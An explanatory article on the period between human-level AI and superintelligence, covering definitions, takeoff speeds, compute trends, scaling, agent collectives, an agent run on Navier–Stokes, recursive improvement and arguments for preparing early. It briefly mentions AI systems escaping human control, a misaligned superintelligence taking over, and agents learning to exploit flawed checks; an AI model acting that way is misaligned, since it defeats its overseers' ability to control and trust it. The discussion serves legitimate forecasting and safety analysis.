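# The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence: possible routes and strategic questions

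## What lies between human-level AI and superintelligence

The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence begins with the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. It ends with the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on almost all tasks. The time between the two is the intermediate period, and its AI systems are called intermediate systems. They would outperform people at a great deal of work, but not everyone at everything. Some of today's models already fit that description in particular fields.

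Writers disagree about whether the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence will take days or decades, and much of their advice depends on the answer. Some of the disagreement is only verbal, because people have defined the two levels differently since the 1960s.

### Where to put the bar for superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with individuals, so a machine could meet the description and still be less capable than a laboratory or a large firm. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than any engineer could. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence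 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers use the term recursive improvement for this loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

I. J. Good expected almost no intermediate period. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he guessed, without any calculation, that it was "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

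Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The problem of keeping such a machine under control is now called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Failure to do this is called misalignment.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far above "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this definition. It excludes a machine that is brilliant at only one thing, but it doesn't specify how many humans the intellect must outperform at once. An AI system that outperforms every individual scientist might not outperform ten thousand of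 them working together.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report first published in June and revised in November, has since tried to settle that question with a deliberately high working bar. It defines an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 10,000, the smallest that fits the definition, the system has to do 100,000 person-years of work within a year. The report compares groups of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

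The definition compares an ASI with a large human group because one AI system can run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a crowd. It limits the group to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep raising the bar. Without that limit, people could in the extreme case match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as the point where adding a large group of people to the system no longer improves its results. They set that definition aside partly because it could raise the bar much higher, since people with powerful AI tools might keep adding something for a long time, and partly because it makes it easy to forget that people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

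With the bar this high, much of what other authors call superintelligence falls inside the intermediate period. A machine that met Good's definition exactly, outperforming every individual but no large organisation, would be an intermediate system. So would one that performed at expert level in all areas, which Genewein and colleagues place between their AGI and their ASI. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses ASI for anything from AI that surpasses the brightest human minds to AI that surpasses all of humanity combined. People who give different dates for "superintelligence" may therefore be thinking of different systems.

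Even DeepMind's version of ASI would be far from omnipotent. An ASI testing a new drug would still have to wait for chemical reactions to finish and for patients to respond. It also could not play provably perfect chess, because that requires searching more possible games than any computer could, though it could play extremely well without that search.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

Takeoff is the rise of AI from about human level to far above it. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock, as Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, relates in a summary of the relevant chapter: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Behind the labels stood a simple equation:

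rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, progress continues at the same pace. Bostrom expected effort to climb after AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and later because the system would do most of the work of improving itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall, so a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes it as saying that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

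Grace found the argument weak because developers would probably have made some of the easy gains Bostrom had in mind, such as letting the system read the whole internet or buying it far more hardware, before it reached human level. Today's models support this objection, since developers trained them on a large part of the internet, with enormous computing budgets, before any of them reached AGI. This removes two reasons for expecting a sudden jump just past human level but does not affect the argument from recursive improvement.

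Researchers define takeoff speeds and endpoints differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom and slow for them. They also allow a second endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. AI could reach that point well before or well after it surpasses people in almost every field. Müller and Bostrom's poll of researchers in 2012 and 2013 used yet another definition of superintelligence, machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of reaching it within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty.

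### Why the line is blurred

The abilities of AI systems are "jagged" in the field's jargon, meaning more uneven than people's. A model can be far better than people at mathematics but worse at something a new employee does without thinking. People also differ in their talents, but someone who can follow a research paper can usually also remember next week what a colleague explained today.

The start of the intermediate period is hard to date because AI abilities develop unevenly. A system becomes an AGI when enough of its weaker abilities reach the level of a typical person, and by then its stronger ones may have been superhuman for years. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already exceed people in many respects. Each skill reaches human level at a different time, so the official start of the period depends on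 how many skills count as "most" in the definition of AGI. Müller and Bostrom ran into this difficulty when they defined human-level AI as a machine that equals or outperforms a typical human in most professions. One expert wrote back to object that they could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have.

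The leading models of December 2026 show the same unevenness. The strongest public ones, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas Amadori and colleagues cite a figure of 15 minutes for the tasks that AI systems could complete on their own in February 2025. In November 2026 an AI research system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. Genewein and colleagues cite the proof in their revised report, which also lists practical weaknesses in today's models: they are poor at continual learning (building lasting skills from experience after training), at tasks involving very long material, and at robust planning. These models are already intermediate systems in parts of mathematics, but overall they still fall short of what the report calls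 AGI.

The end of this period, when AI becomes superintelligent, is no easier to identify than its start. Testing a system directly against DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence would require assembling tens of thousands of experts and waiting ten years. Chess programs can show superhuman strength by playing each other, but no equivalent test exists for general ability, and many existing tests stop being informative once a system reaches the level of human experts. Genewein and colleagues add that people who gave an ASI only mundane work would certainly not recognise it as one.

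The Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure named after two of the report's authors, also supports this view. It defines intelligence as a system's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. The scale has no boundary between human level and the levels just above it. No computer can calculate the score, so it serves here as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum, with AGI and ASI as two regions on it.

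Progress could stop before AI reaches superintelligence. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might one day halt AI's progress, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to far more knowledge. In that case the intermediate period would never end. Genewein and colleagues think a halt at exactly human level is implausible, because several separate obstacles would all have to prove insurmountable. They think it more likely, though with low confidence, that AI will either stall before AGI or move fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI. If the transition is smooth, people could live through much of the intermediate period before they agree that it has started.

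### Effective compute

Since the boundaries are vague, forecasters often track the inputs to AI as well as its capabilities. The usual measure of inputs is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer who doubles the number of chips and finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same result has four times the effective compute.

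Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective computing power from three yearly factors. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, investment in computing grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these give a yearly increase of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective computing power grows a thousandfold in three years, by about the end of the decade.

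These projections assume that current trends continue, and the investment trend is the most vulnerable to a change in investor sentiment. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, budgets will be almost sixteen times as large after three years. If spending stayed level while hardware and algorithms kept improving, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year, or about ninetyfold over three years. That is less than a tenth of the growth expected if spending also kept rising. But if Good was right that moving from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence takes twice the money, spending would reach that level in about nine months at its current growth rate.

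However, it is uncertain how much a given increase in effective compute would improve AI's abilities. If each equal gain in ability requires a tenfold increase in effective compute, a thousandfold increase would produce three such gains. If ability instead grew in proportion to effective compute, the same increase would make AI a thousand times more capable, though it is unclear what that would mean in practice. Genewein and colleagues consider either outcome, or anything in between, possible. Developers can also use the additional effective compute to run more copies of an existing system, which increases the total amount of work done even if no single copy becomes more capable.

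### Five views of the period

People who expect an intermediate period disagree widely about what to do about it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for working on some of the period's problems in advance rather than deferring them to later, more capable AI. Some people think the first superintelligence will decide everything, so little that happens before it matters much. Others want intermediate systems to help make their successors safe. Still others see the transition mainly as a contest between states, or expect AI to change society gradually. They disagree mainly about how long the period will last, whether people can trust the AI systems of that time, whether anyone could pause AI development, and whether a temporary lead could turn into lasting power.

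## The technical routes beyond human level

The route developers take from AGI to ASI partly determines how long the intermediate period lasts and who controls its systems. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes. Developers could make current kinds of models larger, switch to a different kind, organise many human-level systems into groups, or hand AI research over to AI. They could also pursue all four at once. Only the first route has a long enough record for forecasters to fit a trend to it.

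### Scaling up the present kind of model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its prediction error falls along an approximate power law, so each time developers multiply the computing power, data and model size by a fixed factor, the error shrinks by a fixed proportion. These inputs have to grow together. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, outperformed larger models trained on too little data.

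If scaling carried AI past human level, it would do so through a familiar series of releases, each larger or better trained than the last and with more computing power to use on each answer. One argument for expecting this to work is that intelligence is a form of search. A chess program searches through possible moves, and learning is a search through possible explanations, so more computing power should allow more of both. But strong chess programs search only some lines of play, relying on a learned sense of which moves deserve attention. Extra computing power can't recover a good move that a program has firmly ruled out in this way. Genewein and colleagues conclude that, in practice, individual models will need new ideas as well as more computing power.

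The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that halving AI's remaining prediction error takes a million times as much computing power. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each halving takes six years. By Ord's account, developers have already achieved one such halving, and AI's abilities changed enormously along the way. Prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how much the next million-fold increase would improve those abilities. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards. The mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026 don't refute this forecast, since 2027 has not yet begun.

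Developers may run short of data before they run short of money. The DeepMind report cites an estimate that they will exhaust the supply of high-quality human text later this decade. They can replace some of it with simulations and the output of their own models. But a model trained naively on its own output tends to get worse, so developers need a way to select the good examples. This is easy in a game, which has a winner, and much harder in history or management.

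### A change of paradigm

Under the present paradigm, developers train a large transformer, a type of neural network, on human-made data. They then tune it on tasks and feedback, and freeze its internal settings before release. This recipe can change a lot without being replaced. Over the past year, the tuning stages have begun to use as much computing power as the original training, or more. Researchers are also trying to add learning that continues after release, much longer memory and steadier planning. Genewein and colleagues call such additions evolutions of the paradigm and expect AGI to require some of them. An intermediate system of this kind might be a recognisable language model that remembered last month's work and had improved because of it.

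A paradigm shift would replace the network or the way it learns. For example, developers might move to chips that imitate neurons, or train systems from the start by trial and error instead of on human text.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, has proposed a reason why a shift might be necessary. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that systems that learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. The report illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but all of it confined to what people knew before Newton. The report considers this model highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If the hypothesis is correct, a superintelligence might have to form its concepts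 from raw observation and test them against the physical world, which would tie its progress to the speed of experiments.

Nobody has run this experiment, and the hypothesis is still contested. According to the report itself, large groups of systems might surpass human organisations even if the barrier held each system near human level, which limits the hypothesis's practical importance.

Paradigm shifts are the hardest of the four routes to forecast. A new method could need far less data or energy than current ones, or could have limits of its own. Its advantages might also appear only at large scale, in which case someone would have to spend heavily on an unproven idea, using chips and software designed for transformers.

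### The advantages of digital minds

Even if individual systems stopped getting cleverer near human level, developers could still make them faster and run more of them. Digital systems have several advantages over brains, all of which grow with computing power:

- They take in and produce information faster. A current language model can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, because quicker hardware shortens each step and additional hardware lets them pursue many lines of thought in parallel.
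- They can hold far more in memory. Today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- They can move to a better computer, or spread across several, so they need not die with the machine they run on.
- Developers can copy them exactly, including everything they have learnt, and can pause, restore or delete copies as demand changes.
- Copies can share experience directly. If they are identical, they can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings, so that all of them learn from what happened to one.

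Copying makes the largest difference to the size of a workforce. A human researcher takes years to train, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that a laboratory with a working AI researcher could increase the number of copies it runs about twentyfold within hours by pausing other computing jobs, or within weeks by installing more hardware.

Brains might keep some advantages over machines. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep concepts because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know before they can pass it on. A machine that can transmit everything may have less need to compress. Current models seem to have learned many human concepts from human writing, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

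### How a million copies could amount to a superintelligence

DeepMind's threshold for ASI is equivalent to 100,000 person-years of work within a year. A million copies of a human-level system, each working at human speed, would do a million person-years of work in a year. If each copy ran ten times faster, the total would be ten million, a hundred times the threshold, even though no copy would be a genius.

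Developers might reach such numbers quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company able to run a thousand copies could run a million a little over two years later.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks qualitatively better than humans, as humans do compared with other animals. Copying and faster hardware lead directly to the first two. The main dispute about this route is whether enough speed and numbers can substitute for quality.

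The arithmetic only holds if the work can be divided. Many people can search different parts of a library at once, but most of them would have to wait if they were working on a proof in which each step depends on the previous one. Copies also lack the variety of a human population. A million people include thousands of experts, whereas a million copies of a system that is average at chemistry include no chemist. Developers could train some copies as chemists and then duplicate those, and the first AGI would probably exceed most people in many fields anyway. The group's strength would then come partly from having better members as well as more of them.

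Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula in statistics shows how much this matters when a group pools its members' judgements. If the errors of any two of *n* members have a correlation of *r*, the group is worth only this many independent members:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1, ten members are equivalent to about five independent ones, and a million to only about ten. The formula applies to averaging opinions. It is much less relevant to tasks where one success is enough and a reliable check can identify it, because failed attempts then do no harm.

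### Running a collective

Somebody could run such a group centrally, like a company. Human organisations need layers of management because one person can listen to only a few others. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker, so its organisation could be larger and flatter. Alternatively, agents with different owners could buy and sell services, with prices and auctions directing the work. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a similar system of AI services in 2019. In either case, an intermediate system would be an organisation, and testing one member would reveal little about what the whole could do.

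Early experiments suggest that how agents are organised matters a great deal. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a paper on searching documents, reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 180 arrangements of agents. They found that a central coordinator improved results by 80.9% on tasks that agents could do in parallel. Agents working independently multiplied errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. However, coordination overhead grew faster than the number of agents.

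Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, used identical agents, which makes the experiment closer to the case of a million copies. Larger groups did not reliably do better. The best size depended on the type of task, groups needed a capable underlying model, and coordination itself reduced performance. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to predict such results from a small trial, by estimating how many agents in a group contribute independent evidence. As agents join, that number keeps rising in some groups but reaches a hard ceiling in others, after which adding more agents doesn't help.

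### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest demonstration so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly ninety years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point at which speeds grow without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The agents proved that a singularity can occur in a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. The prize rules accept a proof of this "forced" version of the problem as a solution.

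OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new internal model since August 28 when, on September 1, staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other hard questions. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

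The first success was on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each, and shared these among the groups. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

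A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra, an already public model, took another 17 hours to translate it into the programming language Lean so that a computer could check it. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. That is about 13 million tokens per agent, or as much text as a hundred long books.

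OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, although the internal model may cost more or less to run.

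The run shows that thousands of agents can work on one problem for days, exchange partial results and solve something that human specialists had failed to solve for generations. It is much weaker evidence about how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI published no comparison in which 100 agents, or one, worked on Navier–Stokes with the same model and the same total computing power. The model was also new and far more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so some of the success may be due to the ability of each agent rather than the number of them. The run also does not test whether many human-level copies would together amount to a superintelligence, because these agents were already well above human level in mathematics.

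OpenAI's staff chose the targets, moved agents between them and carried ideas from group to group, so the collective did not manage itself. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had earlier built singularities by stacking an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. This was a remarkable step, but the agents worked within a framework that people had invented, so the result does not show that AI can cross the abstraction barrier.

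Credit is also in dispute. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced AI-assisted results on closely related problems, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

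Mathematics also suits large groups unusually well, because one correct proof is enough and Lean can check it, although a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Few other kinds of work have such a reliable check, and agents can learn to exploit a flawed one. Software is an intermediate case, because a program can pass its tests and still be unpleasant to use. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a swarm of agents at the coding company Cursor built a web browser from scratch, which worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". A superintelligence in DeepMind's sense would have to handle work like this as reliably as mathematics, along with nearly everything else large organisations do.

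### Recursive improvement

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which recursive improvement can happen and compare each with a stage in human development.

AI can improve the designs of AI systems, including their code, training methods and chips. Evolution takes many generations to change human genes, but AI could revise its designs in days. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and select programs, has found improvements to chip circuits and faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic operation in neural networks.

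AI systems can also produce data and tools that save later systems effort, as people do with textbooks and instruments. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go this way, without any change to its design. It used search to find better moves than its neural network alone would have chosen, trained the network to prefer those moves, and then repeated the cycle with the improved network. Something similar may happen when developers train a language model on the best results of an earlier model's long reasoning.

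The last mechanism is the division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while growing all his own food, however many books he owned. Specialisation frees time and resources, and a group that reinvests them can support more specialists. This differs from simply having a large collective, which might never become more efficient. Division of labour may turn out to be unimportant for AI, because most "specialists" in today's agent groups are the same general model with different instructions, and the groups gain mainly from working in parallel.

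Intermediate systems on this route would resemble automated research laboratories, and the companies that build the best ones might never release them. The main uncertainty is whether each improvement would shorten or lengthen the time to the next. No earlier technology has improved itself in this way, so forecasters have no precedent for their models.

### Bostrom's other routes

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, AI was one of several possible routes to superintelligence. Another was whole brain emulation, in which scientists would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the result on a computer. This required no theory of intelligence, but the necessary scanning and modelling techniques did not exist, and Bostrom did not expect success within fifteen years. An emulated person would have the same advantages of speed and copying as any other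 digital mind.

Biological enhancement would make people more intelligent. Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos, based on genes associated with intelligence, might add about 11.5 IQ points. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory could add much more. The children would still need about two decades to grow up.

Bostrom was more sceptical of brain–computer interfaces, because implants carry surgical risks and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen. The eye already delivers information to the brain very quickly. Making sense of that information is the slow part, and a faster connection would not help much with it.

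The remaining route was better networks and organisations, which could help people think together more effectively. Bostrom expected gains from this but doubted that it would lead to superintelligence by itself.

Most attention has since moved to AI because it advanced much faster than the alternatives. A programme of embryo selection that began today would produce its first adult researchers in the mid-2040s. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase ten-billion-fold in ten years, about half that time. Even at a much slower rate, AI would far outpace biological enhancement. The idea of superintelligent organisations has survived, but with AI agents in place of most of the people.

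### Combined routes, control and visibility

Progress on each of the four AI routes helps the others. A more efficient algorithm lets a company run more copies of a model, which can do more research, and that research may produce a new paradigm or better training data. OpenAI already combined several routes in the Navier–Stokes run when it put a new model into a large collective, gave the agents the results of earlier agents, and replaced the model with a better version partway through. Developers can also shift money and computing power to another route if one slows down. A forecast that treats the routes separately is therefore likely to underestimate how fast and how resilient progress will be.

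The mix of routes matters politically too. Scaling favours the few companies and states that can afford enormous data centres. It is also relatively easy to observe, because outsiders can count chips, power stations and construction sites without knowing anything about the models.

A new paradigm that needed much less computing power could upset this order. A smaller company could catch up, or a leading one could pull far ahead without adding computing power. Outsiders would have little warning. Even now, as Genewein and colleagues point out, they can only estimate indirectly how much more efficient the leading companies' algorithms have become.

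The owner of a centrally run collective could direct all of its agents, but a market of agents might have no one in charge. Either could become much more capable by adding members, without the release of a new model, so a regulator who tested only individual models would miss the change. The cost of running a large collective may also fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $5 million today would cost about $5,000 in five years. By then a great many people could afford ten thousand agents, though the leading companies would presumably have something better.

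Who would control recursive improvement depends on how much of the chip and AI industry AI has to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes improvements in software, in chip technology and in the number of chips. If better software were enough, control would go to whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly within a single company. If AI also had to improve chip technology, the firms that design and make chips would gain influence, including those in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it had to build more chip factories as well, power would spread to countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

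A software loop would also be harder for outsiders to see than new factories, which take years to build and are impossible to hide. It could run inside existing data centres, and the public might learn of it only when a company chose to announce the results. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it and eleven days after it began training the model.

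## The case for studying the transition in advance, and the case for deferring it

A company could make progress on any of these routes before outsiders noticed, so governments and researchers who want to be ready for superintelligence have to start preparing before they know how it will arrive. Some people who take superintelligence seriously think most of that effort would be wasted, and they favour deferral, which means leaving problems for later, more capable AI to solve.

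They argue that if the first ASI is misaligned, it will take over, and plans for space law or the job market will no longer matter. If it is aligned, it can work on those problems itself, and a system that outperforms ten thousand coordinated experts will solve them better than anyone working on them today. They conclude that alignment is the only problem that needs attention now.

Later AI may also make early work matter much less. A chemist who searches for new drugs by hand just before AI learns to do it much faster makes a difference only until the AI arrives. If the amount of AI labour grows 25-fold a year, next year's systems could repeat a year of this year's work in about two weeks. People who wait will also know more about which problems have come up. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly suggests postponing some philosophical questions because a superintelligence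 "would outperform the current cast of thinkers".

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). For example, they expect molecular manufacturing and technologies that reshape people's preferences to come late, and see limited value in preparing for them now beyond training a few experts. But they think deferral fails for many other problems, mainly because events will move too fast.

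### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They start from the growth of research effort, which is about 4% a year for people worldwide and about 25-fold a year for AI systems. AI research effort grows this fast because each year the computing power available to run the systems grows 2.5-fold and they run ten times more efficiently.

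They say AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, which is the ratio of their annual growth rates, 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling time, the ratio is about eighty, since AI research effort doubles roughly every eleven weeks and human effort every eighteen years. On either measure, AI would do most of the world's research soon after it caught up with human researchers.

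Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model of economic growth and found that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or a little less than double each year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and recursive improvement of software never takes off. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress.

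The model leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, which is a large part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, but that figure is a guess. Their conservative scenario still exceeds it a thousand times over, yet if a drug trial takes three years, ten million times as much thinking may not shorten it at all. They reply that average progress across all fields is what matters, and that mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance much faster than other fields. This is a good reply about the average, but many of the dangers that worry them, such as new weapons, depend on physical technologies, where progress would be slower. Governments would find it much easier to cope with a century of progress in mathematics in a decade than with a century of weapons development in the same time.

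MacAskill has since given a more modest estimate for AI research itself. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his best guess was that fully automating it would bring three to five years of AI progress in one year, rather than ten or more. He still called massive acceleration "the key challenge".

To show why speed alone would be a problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that decade, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

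If everything sped up equally, history would run the same course in less time, but people can't think or learn ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only 1 hour 40 minutes a day. People would have about a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions, argue about them and write laws.

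Institutions also have schedules that better technology doesn't shorten. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Forethought suggests this may be one reason a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If a century of progress happened in a decade, 15 days would bring as much technological change as five months do now.

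The main challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in such a decade are:

- AI systems that escape human control
- engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals
- people who use AI to seize power
- tools that let a regime fix its values permanently, such as perfectly loyal AI officials
- the rights and welfare of digital minds, if some AI systems turn out to be conscious
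- claims to resources in space
- competition that rewards whoever is least careful
- AI persuasion, and the opposite danger that people ignore good advice from AI
- sharing out a great deal of new wealth
- discoveries that nobody has yet imagined

### Problems that will not wait

Deferral fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. Models that can flood public debate with tailored propaganda may come before models that can help govern such models. People may also use intermediate systems to seize power, and they would be unlikely to ask a later superintelligence to help return it.

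Sometimes people can delay the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement against sending probes to settle other star systems without wide approval, which would leave time to consult a superintelligence about who should own those systems. This defers the question of ownership, but diplomats would have to negotiate the agreement before anyone could launch the probes.

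In other cases, the chance to influence a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how many countries later build drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The previous significant agreement had lasted almost sixty years with hardly any change. This is good evidence that early rules persist, though that could include badly written ones.

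Treaties and new institutions take years to set up, and AI may not speed this up much. It can draft a treaty in seconds, but legislatures and voters still need time to accept it. Officials also need time to learn enough about AI to judge the advice they get from it. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for several years. A president who began a four-year term at the start of MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade would be in office for forty years' worth of technological change. Voters and company boards might have no chance to replace their leaders before the most important decisions.

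The argument from delays is only as strong as the forecast that the transition will be fast. If the intermediate period lasted thirty years, countries would have time to hold several elections and negotiate many treaties, and governments could safely leave more for later.

### The bargain over future resources

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

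The two options give the same amount on average, so the preference depends on how much each additional share is worth. Economists represent this with a utility function. If the function is concave, each additional slice adds less than the one before, as a second house adds less to most people's lives than the first. The square root is a simple example. If *x* is a country's share of all future resources and its utility is √x, the comparison is:

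a guaranteed 20%: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

a 20% chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.2

The guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much. The leading country gains as well. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing gives it an expected utility of 0.8, while a guaranteed 80% share gives it √0.8, or about 0.89. So both countries have a reason to sign. Once the leader has won, however, it has everything, with a utility of 1, and keeping the agreement would reduce that to 0.89.

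The opportunity for an agreement shrinks before the race is over. A leader with a 95% chance of winning would reject an 80% share. It would still accept 95%, but its gain from the agreement would have fallen from about 0.09 to about 0.02, which may not be worth years of negotiation. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each country thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each would accept any share above 36%, so an equal split satisfies both. If each thinks its chance is 75%, each would need more than 56%, and no split satisfies both.

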